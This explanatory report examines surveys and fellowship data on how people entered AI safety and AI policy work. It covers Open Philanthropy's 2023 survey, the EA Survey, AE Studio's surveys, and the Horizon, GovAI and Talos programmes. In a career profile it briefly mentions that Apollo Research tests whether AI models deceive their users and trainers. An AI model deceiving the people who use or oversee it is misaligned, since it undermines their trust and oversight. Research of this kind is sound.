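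Some people came to AI safety through both LessWrong and EA. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on how AI models work internally, told Bergal that at 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky, which led him to LessWrong and EA. He had been fairly sure he would go into finance, but at Cambridge he spent time with the EA group, and a call with 80,000 Hours made a career in AI safety seem more practical. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, read the same story and LessWrong at school, but did not expect very capable AI soon until he encountered the idea again through EA in about 2020.

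## Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a second survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. As in 2020, it asked people to name the four influences that had mattered most to their careers, without suggesting any answers. Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the foundation's capacity-building team was funding. Asya Bergal, who works on that team, published the result in March 2026.

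The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so later. Some had jobs at AI companies, others at organisations doing technical safety research, policy work or capacity building, and others were promising people early in their careers. Bergal does not say how many belonged to each group, so, as in 2020, an unknown number were outside the AI safety workforce. She also published much less than Rose did. Her post gives the answers to one question, with no response rate, no prompted ratings and no figures on what had hindered people.

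In the post, Bergal also argues that many people whom organisations such as METR now hire for research or policy would do more good by starting or joining capacity-building projects, and she offers the survey as evidence that such projects change careers. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so a high figure reflects well on its grants. But she acknowledges the survey's weaknesses and tells readers not to treat the results as current.

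### What the 60% measures

The 60% is a share of people, whereas the 45–50% for factors linked to EA and its neighbours in 2020 is a share of picks, so the two figures don't by themselves show a rise. Funded programmes would have 15% of all picks if each of the 60% gave them one of their four places, and 60% if each gave them all four.

Bergal lists 25 influences that at least five people named, and together they received 426 mentions. That is roughly a third of all picks, if every respondent filled all four places (1,316 picks). The rest went to things like a partner, natural curiosity or a programme that few other people mentioned.

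The 60% figure also does not measure EA's share. It includes people who named MATS, which does not present itself as an EA programme, and leaves out anyone who came to the field through Peter Singer's books and named no funded organisation.

An influence can also make someone's top four while having only a modest counterfactual effect, such as helping them start earlier. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that friends in Oxford may have led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Julian Hazell, a colleague, called a career grant and a fellowship very important, but would probably have found a way into AI governance without them.

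Others have since quoted the figure with fewer qualifications. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career guide, reports that over 60% of "several hundred people in the field" cited a specific project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. It omits the survey's year and any warning about how the funder found the respondents. The guide uses the figure to argue that AI safety would have grown much less without this kind of work, but the survey measured only what respondents credited for their choices. 80,000 Hours also has a stake in the answer because a fifth of the respondents named it, and Bergal commented on drafts of the guide.

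Bergal claims more than the survey can support when she writes of "large and predictable effects" on people now in the field. The survey asked people who had entered the field, or nearly had, to look back. To find out whether an effect is predictable, a funder would have to start with everyone a programme reached and see how many entered the field. The 82 people who named a university group could be about 8% of 1,000 students who joined such groups or about 0.4% of 20,000, and the survey results would be the same in either case.

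### EA, AI safety and rationalist influences

University groups were the most common category, with 82 respondents (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 (20%), the EA Global and EAGx conferences with 38 (12%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing with 37 (11%). Bergal's team sorted the open-ended answers into categories by hand, and she calls the choice of categories somewhat subjective. The table below arranges the categories by subject.

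| Subject | Respondents who named each influence, out of 329 |
|---|---|
| General EA | 80,000 Hours 66; EA Global and EAGx 38; William MacAskill's writing 17; Peter Singer's writing 14; Toby Ord's writing 12; EA Forum 11; Centre for Effective Altruism 6; Global Priorities Institute 5; Rethink Priorities 5 |
| AI-specific | Redwood Research 9 (of whom 7 named its MLAB or REMIX bootcamps); SERI MATS 6; AGISF online 5 |
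| Rationalist | Yudkowsky's writing 37; Lightcone 15 (of whom 12 named LessWrong); Scott Alexander's writing 9; ESPR 7 |
| Unclear | University groups 82; "broad group" 22; Open Philanthropy 14; Nick Bostrom's writing 12; Future of Humanity Institute 9; FTXF 7; GCP 7; Atlas Fellowship 6; Cold Takes 5 |

MacAskill and Ord are philosophers who helped start EA. SERI MATS is the old name of MATS, and AGISF online is the online version of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Redwood Research is a technical safety organisation in Berkeley whose bootcamps taught machine learning and how to study the inner workings of AI models. Alexander writes a blog that many rationalists read. ESPR is a summer camp on reasoning for teenagers.

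The last row lists influences that do not fit under a single heading. FTXF was the charitable arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and it funded work on AI, biosecurity and EA. GCP ran workshops for students on threats to humanity, and the Atlas Fellowship supported talented teenagers. Cold Takes is a blog about AI and many other topics by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy. Bergal does not define "broad group".

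A reader could classify some of these entries differently. Ord's *The Precipice* is a general EA book that covers many threats to humanity's survival, but Ryan Kidd told Bergal that it convinced him AI was the most pressing of them, as an AI-specific book might have.

Reclassifying a few entries would not change the main contrast. At most 20 people, or 6% of respondents, named any of the AI-specific entries (the total if nobody named more than one). More than three times as many named 80,000 Hours.

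The larger entries can't be added in the same way, because one person could name up to four. University groups, 80,000 Hours and the conferences were named 186 times in total, but some people surely named more than one of them, since student groups send members to conferences and to career advisers. About 197 people (60%) named at least one funded programme, and the published counts don't show how many of them named only one.

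The largest entry, "university group", is also the hardest to interpret, because it could mean an AI safety group or an EA group. Bergal writes that university and local groups have mostly focused on one or the other. Three of the people whose careers she describes came through Harvard's AI safety circle, and two of them credit its student group by name. If a quarter of the 82 respondents meant an AI safety group, the maximum number who could have named something AI-specific would double from about 20 to about 40. If nearly all of them meant EA groups, EA's lead would be wider than the table suggests. An organiser therefore can't use the survey to decide which kind of group to start.

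Groups, 80,000 Hours and EA conferences did well in both the 2020 and 2023 surveys, even though the second reached more people and mostly covered a later period. The most obvious change is in what people read, with MacAskill and Ord now appearing alongside Singer, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. This makes sense given that Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020 and MacAskill published a widely promoted book on the long-run future in 2022. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ranked fourth in 2020 on the unweighted version of the same question, is missing from the 2023 table, which lists influences with as few as five mentions.

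### Why so few people named an AI safety programme

The survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when most of these programmes were new. This helps explain why MATS received only six mentions and an online course only five, although people in the field now consider these programmes central. Kidd took part in the MATS pilot and was helping to run the whole programme by late 2022. The people MATS trained had little time to settle into careers, let alone be noticed by someone compiling a list for a funder.

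The programmes had also reached far fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that 220 respondents had used 80,000 Hours' advice and 20 had been through MATS. Then 66 mentions for 80,000 Hours and 6 for MATS would each mean that 30% of users put it in their top four. Readers could make this comparison only if Open Philanthropy published how many respondents had used each programme.

Counts this low are also noisy. If the foundation repeated the survey with another 329 similar people, a programme with six mentions could easily get three or ten. So the order of entries near the bottom of the table is close to meaningless, but the gap between 80,000 Hours and MATS is far too large to be due to chance.

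AI-specific programmes have since grown a great deal. BlueDot Impact, which runs the successor to the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs, according to 80,000 Hours. That is close to the estimate of 1,100 for the entire field in 2025. The BlueDot figure probably includes many jobs that the narrower estimate left out, since it is much less plausible that almost everyone in AI safety has taken a BlueDot course.

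80,000 Hours supposes, for illustration, that the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to enter the field, which would amount to nearly 100 extra careers. The result shows how a small effect could add up, but it doesn't measure what BlueDot achieved. Still, a survey of people who entered the field in 2025 would almost certainly find many more than five mentions of BlueDot.

### How the foundation found its respondents

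Bergal describes the sampling as ad hoc and says some names came from organisations that do capacity building themselves. The 2020 survey had a similar weakness.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose such organisations supplied 100 of the 329 respondents, and 85 of them named a funded programme. For the overall share to be 60%, 112 of the other 229 respondents (49%) must also have named one. The true gap could be smaller or larger. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data, but she has not published corrected figures.

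She also warns that respondents may have thought of the foundation's grantees because the foundation was asking, the same priming problem as in 2020. Only 14 respondents (4%) named Open Philanthropy itself, so most did not simply thank the funder, but weaker priming could still have led people to think of a student group before a schoolteacher.

The 60% figure is still useful evidence. Hundreds of people whom the funder considered promising filled in a form with no suggested answers, and a majority wrote down something it had funded. That would not have happened if the work it funded had influenced no one. But 60% is probably too high for everyone doing AI safety work in 2023, because the sampling and the priming both push it upwards.

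The survey is also a poor guide to what has happened since. Bergal thinks people now more often discover AI safety directly, whereas many more came through EA before 2023, but this is not a survey result. The survey could not have detected such a change, because it ended when she thinks the change began, and the published table does not separate earlier from later arrivals.

Her view deserves some weight, since she talks to many people who enter the field and has no obvious reason to play down EA's role. The nine careers she describes also suggest that the direct route already existed. Five of the nine people mention EA groups or the EA community as part of their path. Three others came to AI safety through Harvard's AI safety circle, and one through a book and people already interested in the subject.

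Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a later survey of this kind, and Bergal mentions only those of 2020 and 2023. A new survey might be less limited by the two-to-four-year delay that affected the 2020 one. Bergal (abergal on LessWrong) wrote in 2026 that many people, including some university students, now go from first getting involved to doing useful work in under a year.

### Two careers step by step

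Bergal could not publish what respondents had written about their lives, so she asked some people whose work she admires how they got into it. She says she cherry-picked them to some extent. Everyone she chose had begun AI safety work within the previous five years and was, in her opinion, already doing some good. The accounts help show how influences combine, but they can't show how common any path is.

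Neel Nanda's path involved many more than four influences. Between reading Yudkowsky's fan fiction and meeting the EA group at Cambridge, he attended ESPR at 17 or 18 and got to know people in the community, but he still found AI safety "kind of weird and vague".

Nanda had been trying to work out whether he wanted to spend his life on AI safety. On the 80,000 Hours call in his second year, the adviser persuaded him to gather information instead and put him in touch with people in the field. He already knew some of them but had not thought to approach them.

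He then nearly took a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. The pandemic had made a master's degree unappealing, and he decided to spend a year on three AI safety internships. He considers his work at the Future of Humanity Institute fairly useless in terms of impact, and his remote internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI a bit of a mess. His DeepMind internship showed him that AI safety could be an ordinary career with skills he could learn. Anthropic then offered him a job, and he found a mentor, Chris Olah, and a kind of research that suited him. He says he was almost certain to stay from that point.

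A list of four influences on Nanda's career would leave out several that mattered. The EA group and the call with 80,000 Hours both seem to belong on it. But it is hard to say what would have happened without the call, because he already had friends and contacts who might have given him the same push a year later. It is equally hard to say what he would have done if the pandemic had not spoiled the alternative.

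Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who use and train them. During his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He studied cognitive science and computer science and then began a doctorate in machine learning, to prepare for work on AI safety. In 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund with roots in EA, let him start safety research on the side. He paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. He came to believe that deception by AI systems was the most important problem and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo to build them.

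Hobbhahn says that in the early years, people he looked up to took AI safety seriously and nudged him towards it. He says the grant removed his worries about money and career stability, and encouraged him because someone was willing to back him. He credits MATS with giving him time to develop a research plan and find the first members of his team, and says Apollo definitely would not exist without it. Apollo also needed start-up money from donors, and his mentor, Evan Hubinger, was among those who encouraged him to try.

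Hobbhahn had already been preparing to work on AI safety for more than seven years, so MATS did not recruit him to the field. Its largest effect may have been on the people who now work at an organisation he would not have started without it. If those employees had filled in the survey, they might not have mentioned MATS, and a response from Hobbhahn would have added only one mention, the same as a response from someone who thought the programme had just been a good summer.

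The survey also can't easily separate the effect of a programme from the effect of the people someone meets there. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood, told Asya Bergal that he probably got his job because he talked to Redwood's chief executive in a hot tub at a retreat connected with Harvard's AI safety group. The credit could go to the group, the retreat or the chief executive. A capacity-building worker who read Bergal's post on the EA Forum was struck by how often the stories involved direct personal encouragement, and wondered how to provide more of it in online courses. When a funder pays for a retreat, the benefit may come from the conversations people have there, which are harder to fund directly.

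### Should AI companies count as results?

These accounts treat every career in AI safety as a gain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bergal's post objected that, loosely speaking, capacity building around existential risk also led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter was not sure these companies should be counted, but wrote that if they are, capacity building has probably done much more harm than good so far, because the companies have sped up the development of the systems that the field fears.

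Another commenter, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought a negative total was quite plausible but not obvious. He thought anyone who counts the costs that broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and a community that people now consult about what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from faster progress.

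Bergal gave a similar reply. She argued that if the movement is blamed for speeding up AI companies, it should also be credited for the wider effort to prevent catastrophe, and she suspects the world would be worse off without that effort. She doubts that AI would have arrived late enough in such a world for society to use the extra time well, and thinks people would have faced the risks with less understanding. She also expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than earlier ones may have, because so much money and interest now comes from elsewhere.

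The disagreement depends largely on how much sooner powerful AI is arriving because these three companies exist, and nobody in the exchange offered an estimate. As with individual careers, the question is what would have happened otherwise. If OpenAI had never started, another company might have built similar systems a few months later, or several years later. Bergal's position would be fairly easy to defend if the delay were a few months, but much harder if it were many years.

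The charge also applies unevenly to EA community building. DeepMind was founded in 2010, when EA had barely begun to organise, so it can count as a result of community building only if the definition includes the older circle around Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Anthropic was founded in 2021, when EA groups, conferences and career advice were well established. The same definition should apply to good and bad results, so anyone who counts the 37 mentions of Yudkowsky's writing as a success for community building should also count any part he played in inspiring people to found AI companies.

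The same problem affects the workforce figures, because many safety researchers work at these companies. If community building gets credit for safety jobs at Anthropic because it helped to create the company, it is also partly responsible for the employees who make the company's models more powerful.

Other commenters asked whether today's training programmes do harm in the same way, by preparing people who go on to make AI more capable. One of them answered with made-up numbers. Imagine 10,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme that sends 500 people to each side. The ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, which the commenter considered a clear improvement even though half the trainees had gone to the wrong side. (A commenter speaking for MATS put the real split among its alumni at eight in safety jobs for each one in capabilities work.)

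The example works only if the ratio is what matters. The 500 extra capabilities researchers would increase their number by 5%, and if the main danger is that AI arrives before anyone is ready, faster progress could cancel out some of the gain. Another commenter worried that safety researchers' methods for making today's models more reliable may help companies sell and deploy them faster, without solving the problem of controlling much more capable ones.

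If the comments are his, Habryka expects capacity building to be very harmful when it mainly moves people into places where they have reasons to build stronger AI or gain power for themselves, and very good when it puts them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. The survey can't test this, because a mention of a career adviser counts the same whether the advice led someone to a think tank or to a team building the next model.

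Bergal accepts that capacity building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make things worse. Her personal best guess is that the good has substantially outweighed the harm, even allowing for what Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder convicted of defrauding its customers, did. Seven of the 329 respondents named FTX's charitable arm among the four most important influences on their careers.

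## Open surveys of effective altruists and of alignment researchers

Open Philanthropy's two surveys reached only people whom the foundation or its contacts had picked, but anyone can fill in the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* encouraged people to respond if they broadly identified with EA or had any involvement in its community, "however loosely". That year, 2,078 people responded, roughly 40% fewer than in 2022.

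No funder decides who answers, but the sample isn't random. Nobody keeps a register of effective altruists, so Rethink Priorities can't tell how well its respondents represent the movement, and it suspects that less engaged people often don't take part. The sample also depends heavily on who shares the link. Of the 2024 respondents, 29.4% came from a direct email, 18.5% from 80,000 Hours and 14.6% from Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog.

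### How people found EA

Respondents most often first heard of EA from a personal contact (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and a book, article or blog post (12.7%). When they could select everything that had been important in getting them involved, 59.2% chose 80,000 Hours, 45% personal contact with EAs, 34.2% GiveWell and 30.6% an EA group.

Rethink Priorities also coded 1,196 written answers by whether EA outreach led to the person's first contact with EA. In 373 cases (31.2%) it found active outreach, such as an advertisement, a student group or a podcast interview with a prominent EA. In another 287 (24%) it found passive outreach, where people came across something EAs had made, for example by searching online for effective careers. The two kinds of outreach together accounted for 55.2% of answers, and the remaining 44.8% of people heard of EA in other ways, such as from a friend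 or in a news article by an outsider.

The 55.2% could be too high or too low as a measure of what outreach caused. A student who heard about EA from her flatmate doesn't count as reached by outreach, even if the flatmate had joined through a university group, while someone who heard about it on a podcast does, even if he would have read Peter Singer a month later anyway. The figure also covers the whole movement, including people with no interest in AI, and it describes how they first heard of EA rather than how anyone got a job.

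### From the movement to the workforce

The survey's career figures for 2024 group people by type of work, not by cause. Research was the most common main strategy (18.5%), but that could include research on vaccines or farm animals as well as AI.

Opinions about AI are a poor substitute for data on who works in AI safety. *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) reports that about 70% of respondents, roughly 1,300 people, rated AI risk a top or near-top priority. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that 1,100 people work in the entire field. Most of the 1,300 must be doing something else.

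The 2019 EA Survey came closer to counting workers. It asked people which fields they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study in. Of the 1,206 who answered, 103 (8.5%) named machine learning and 13 (1%) named technical AI safety. Among LessWrong members, 4% named technical AI safety.

The 1% is the share of EAs who work on AI safety, not the share of AI safety workers who are EAs, so it doesn't show that EA supplied hardly any of the technical workforce. Similarly, most doctors' children don't become doctors, but many doctors could still have a parent in the profession.

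Let *E* be the number of EAs, *p* the share of them who work on AI safety, and *N* the number of AI safety workers outside EA. Then EAs' share of the workforce is

*pE* ÷ (*pE* + *N*)

The EA Survey could at best provide *p*. Suppose there are 10,000 EAs and 5% of them, or 500 people, work on AI safety. The table shows how much their share of the AI safety workforce depends on the number of non-EAs in it.

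| AI safety workers outside EA | Total workforce | EA share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 83% |
| 600 | 1,100 | 45% |
| 2,500 | 3,000 | 17% |

The 5% is the same in every row, so a survey that reaches only EAs can't distinguish between the rows, however many people fill it in.

The number of EAs is also unknown. If there were 20,000 and the other figures stayed the same, 1,000 would work on AI safety, and the share in the middle row would rise to 63% of a workforce of 1,600. Using the EA Survey this way requires good estimates of the size of the movement and of the field outside it, and neither exists.

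### AE Studio's paired surveys

A survey of the workforce itself would avoid this problem. AE Studio, a for-profit company that does its own alignment research, ran two surveys in 2024. One covered about 125 researchers working on technical alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and the other covered about 250 EAs active in other causes. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that they recruited virtually all the researchers by posting on LessWrong, with a promise to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. The company recruited the EAs through the EA Forum.

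Neither survey can show how many alignment researchers came from EA. AE Studio asked researchers about their role, their involvement in alignment and engagement with its community, their personalities, their moral values, and what they thought their colleagues believed. The write-up mentions no question about how they entered the field or whether they identified with EA.

A reader pointed out that many alignment researchers are also EAs and asked how AE Studio had dealt with the overlap. The company replied that some overlap was unavoidable, but it thought the samples were completely different because the two groups gave such different answers when asked how involved they were in alignment. That difference shows that few of the EAs who answered did alignment research, but it doesn't show how many of the alignment researchers were EAs.

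It is also unclear how typical the 125 researchers were. They included at least one person each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio said that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. A reader who gave up halfway through the questionnaire suspected that busy senior people had done the same, leaving a more junior group. The list of employers doesn't settle this, because a company would be listed even if its only respondent was a junior researcher.

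Another respondent filled in the survey after seeing it promoted in the chat group of AI Safety Camp, a training programme short of money, and wanted the camp to get the $40. The camp received $1,480, or 40%, of the $3,720 that researchers directed to charities. AE Studio answered that only 7 of 124 participants said they were involved with the camp, and that others may have chosen it because of its public appeal for funds. The same respondent noticed that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. This suggests that the mix of junior and senior people can substantially change a headline result.

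### The dispute with Rethink Priorities

In AE Studio's survey of effective altruists, respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, although they expected other effective altruists to rank AI risk first.

Staff at Rethink Priorities thought this was overstated. In their own, much larger samples, global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk, and both were well ahead of animal welfare. The most engaged people favoured AI risk more strongly than the rest. AE Studio suggested that the results differed because it had looked for people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, while the EA Survey included many people who were less involved. Rethink Priorities replied that its data included more than 500 employees of EA organisations and 800 people working directly on a cause, and that both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity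 highest.

The two surveys also asked different questions. A respondent could call every cause on AE Studio's list "very promising", while the EA Survey asked how much of a priority each should be when the movement allocates resources. AE Studio accepted that Rethink Priorities' results were a better guide for deciding what to do on this point, because the EA Survey had a larger sample and a more precise question, but it stood by its own findings.

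Rethink Priorities had the better argument about engagement, because it looked at the people AE Studio had in mind and found a different ranking. Neither side could show that its sample represented the movement. Their dispute is a reason to be cautious about the survey of alignment researchers, which had half as many respondents as the disputed one and can't be checked against a larger survey.

### How the place of advertising affects the result

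Advertising a survey on the EA Forum and LessWrong can inflate EAs' measured share of the field, as Open Philanthropy's choice of nominators did. If EAs make up 45% of the field but are four times as likely as their colleagues to see the post, and everyone who sees it is equally willing to answer, EAs will make up about 77% of respondents. Collecting ten times as many answers through the same two sites would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

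The EA Survey shows how much results can depend on where respondents were recruited. In 2024, 25.4% of respondents said Astral Codex Ten had been important in getting them involved in EA. That figure fell to 16.8% when Rethink Priorities excluded everyone who had reached the survey through the blog. Excluding those who had come through 80,000 Hours lowered that organisation's figure from 59.2% to 53.2%. The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, because excluding a blog's referrals also removes some people it did influence.

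Older surveys of people interested in AI safety had the same difficulty. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* uses a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. Someone who worked on the survey estimated, from the timing of the responses, that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. If the survey had asked what first interested people in AI safety, many would surely have named his videos.

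### What other surveys asked

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover how a sound sample of AI safety staff entered the field or whether they identified with EA. Recent surveys mostly concern beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, on their familiarity with safety research and on which arguments changed their minds. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave their views on when powerful AI would arrive, how dangerous it was and where money should go. One reader complained that the organisers had invited people partly for holding similar views, and guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject.

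In 2023, Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed AI safety experts more directly about EA. They wrote to 54 experts and received 19 replies. Most of those who answered the question thought engaging with EA improved people's safety work, though some mentioned a cultish reputation and a pull towards abstract or unproductive research. Respondents were evenly split on whether people outside EA who did important safety work viewed the movement favourably. The organisers advised reading the results as the opinions of experts whom experienced staff at the Centre knew well, and noted that they were less likely to know people who thought EA made the work worse.

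A better survey could start from McAleese's list of roughly 120 organisations. Researchers could compile the names of their safety staff, choose a few hundred at random and keep contacting them until most had answered. The sample would have the same gaps as the list, but anyone could see what they were. A few hundred answers collected this way would be more useful than several thousand from a survey advertised in a forum post.

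### Being an EA and coming through EA

Even a perfect sample could give a misleading answer if the questionnaire asked only whether people identified with EA, because some who did will have joined the movement after entering the field. Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey first got involved at an average age of 26.7, and recent joiners at about 28, by which age many people have already started a career. An engineer might take a safety job, make friends with colleagues who go to EA conferences and start going herself. If she then identified with EA, the survey would count her, although EA did not recruit her into the field.

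*The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a growing number of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. After FTX collapsed in 2022, some began to call themselves "EA-adjacent". There are also strategic reasons to avoid the name. Most of the experts who answered Justen and colleagues agreed that EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should generally drop the brand. Nanda (2025), however, announced in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he still identified as an effective altruist and not as EA-adjacent.

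These two groups bias the count in opposite directions. Suppose that 100 of the 500 EAs in the field of 1,100 joined EA after they started work on AI safety, and that 150 of the 600 other workers came in through EA but no longer use the name. A question about identity would give 500 people, or 45%, and a question about how they entered would give 550, or 50%. If instead 250 had joined EA late and only 50 had dropped the name, the question about entry would give 300, or 27%, while the question about identity would still give 45%.

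The EA Survey probably misses many people who have left the movement, along with any AI safety jobs they hold. About three quarters of the 2022 respondents whom Rethink Priorities could track did not reappear in the 2024 data. This does not measure how many left, because many may have skipped the survey or used a different email address.

Asking people when they first encountered EA and when they first worked on AI safety would be more useful than asking whether they identify as effective altruists. The two dates would distinguish an engineer who joined EA after starting safety work from a student whose EA group introduced her to the field. Asking whether people had ever called themselves effective altruists would also identify those who no longer do.

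## Where AI policy staff came from

Little of the survey evidence concerns people who work on AI policy in governments and think tanks. Most public information about them comes from fellowships that train people for these jobs, and from journalists who have asked who pays the fellows. The three main fellowships are Horizon in Washington, Talos in Brussels, and GovAI, which is in London and, since 2025, also in Washington.

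### Horizon in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies to work in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years. According to its call for 2027 fellows, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), successful applicants spend January to March on a part-time remote course about how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. They then choose which offices to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Most receive more than one offer. Horizon pays standard fellows $130,000 a year and junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, $78,000. The host office directs the fellow's work.

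In a 2026 job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and would place another 35 that year. It says over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an older profile for donors, put the share who stayed in policy and public service at 100%, but that figure was likely to fall as more fellows finished.

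The 90% includes jobs that have nothing to do with AI. One of the three employers Horizon names as examples is a national commission on biotechnology. Many fellows would probably have gone into government even without Horizon. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, a Harvard study of more than 2,000 applicants to four US fellowships, found that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job in the year after the programme. If Horizon had an effect of that size, about 60 of every 90 alumni now in policy or government would have been there anyway.

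Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest, $11.8 million (39% of the total), came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple are also Open Philanthropy's main donors. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on other people's donations. The share from donors with EA ties is at least 39%, but the filings don't show how much higher.

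### GovAI in London and Talos in Brussels

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in Oxford in 2016. Until 2024 it operated under Effective Ventures, the charity that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its fellows spend three months working with a supervisor on a project of their choice, attend seminars and get to know people in the field.

The programme grew from 36 fellows in 2024 to 81 in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026), although the director's introduction to the second report gives the 2025 figure as 74. GovAI's funders in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of which support work on risks from AI.

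About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the others are studying, in temporary posts or working in another field, which can include other kinds of AI safety work. The share in the AI safety workforce could therefore be higher than 60%, or lower, since a job in AI governance may concern labour markets or data centres, which GovAI's own researchers study.

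GovAI's alumni have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, the US Senate, think tanks and AI companies. GovAI does not publish how many went to each, and a count would not show differences in seniority. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI, is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to GovAI. She probably has more influence on British policy than several junior officials combined.

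Applications for GovAI fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 18,000 in 2025. The EA Survey drew only 2,078 responses in 2024, so most of the 2025 applicants probably had no connection with EA. But GovAI has places for fewer than one applicant in 200, so anywhere from none to all of its fellows could be effective altruists. It publishes no figures on how fellows first became interested in AI.

Some AI policy staff had already worked in government for years. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a man who had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office before becoming a GovAI fellow and then a senior fellow at IAPS, an AI policy think tank in Washington. GovAI and IAPS can both count him among their alumni, though neither brought him into public service. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes a woman who did ERA's fellowship, was then a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at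 Microsoft. As with Priya's three programmes, adding up the alumni lists would count the same person more than once.

Talos prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, mainly in Brussels. In a donation appeal, it claimed 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) as successful placements. That figure includes anyone who was already on the way to such a job, and an organisation asking for money has an incentive to define success broadly. A short traineeship at a think tank, for example, is much weaker evidence of a career than a permanent post at the European Commission.

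GovAI is another route into EU AI policy, besides Talos. Some of its alumni joined the EU AI Office, and its director of policy, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models. A headcount of EU officials would leave him out, because he influenced European rules without being on the EU's staff.

### Politico's investigation

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was funding the salaries of "more than a dozen" AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay people to work in government.

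The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two congressional committees that deal with AI.

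Politico inferred from this that a network of people close to EA was pushing Washington to worry about human extinction, perhaps drawing attention away from present harms such as biased or inaccurate systems. Critics quoted in the article also feared that licensing would protect large companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

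The evidence that fellows took part in policymaking is fairly good. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that the fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI. There is much less evidence that they pushed their funder's views. A spokesperson for one of the three senators, Todd Young, said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Other offices said senior staff supervised the fellows.

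Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, direct people to particular offices or select them for their beliefs about long-term risks. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

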